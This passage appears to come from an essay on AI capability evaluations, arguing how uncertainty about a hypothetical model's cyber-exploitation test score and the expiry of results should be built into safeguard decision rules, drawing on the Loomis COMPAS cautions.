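The disclaimer would also be true whether Larch 3 had exploited 3 flaws or 110, and whether the developer had run the test well or badly, so it can't help a reader tell those cases apart. A useful warning should let readers identify at least one conclusion they would otherwise have drawn but shouldn't.

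#### Putting a warning into the decision rule

Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results suggest that even a well-written warning may change readers' estimates without changing their decisions. If developers can estimate an error, they should therefore account for it in the decision rule as well as warn readers about it.

If Larch 3 had exploited 34 flaws instead of 42, the upper end of the 95% interval would have been 37%, and the rule would have allowed ordinary safeguards. But if doubling the budget again had added another seven successes, the upper end would have been 43%. A reader could understand the elicitation warning and still accept the wrong decision, because the rule made no allowance for it.

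The developer could instead require the interval to stay below 34%, leaving 6 points for improvement with a larger budget. The right allowance is uncertain, because the next doubling of the budget might add more or less than the last one did. The developer could also keep increasing the budget until the score stopped rising, which would require more testing but less guesswork.

The missing outcome data are different, because no adjustment to the 35% would turn it into a probability of attack. The warning can only rule out using the figure as one. Lowering the limit from 40% to 30% would make the developer more cautious but would not show that either level corresponds to a particular amount of harm.

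#### When a result expires

The court in Loomis wanted its cautions to change with the evidence. If researchers validated COMPAS in Wisconsin, for example, courts should remove the caution about local validation or explain what the study found. Slobogin also recommends regular audits of risk tools, preferably by independent bodies. Changes in policing, the local population or alternatives to prison can make an old reoffending rate wrong.

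A test result can become less useful even if the AI model stays the same. New tools may draw out better performance, or software companies may fix the kinds of flaws included in the test. If the developer changes the model, the old score describes a version that people may no longer be using. The six-month limit for Larch 3 is a judgement, chosen so that someone has to review the result even if nobody reports a change.

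When the result expires, the developer should repeat the test with the best tools then available and a new sample of flaws. It would learn little about either kind of change by only rerunning the old test on the same version. Until the developer has a new result, it should not use the old result to justify weaker safeguards.
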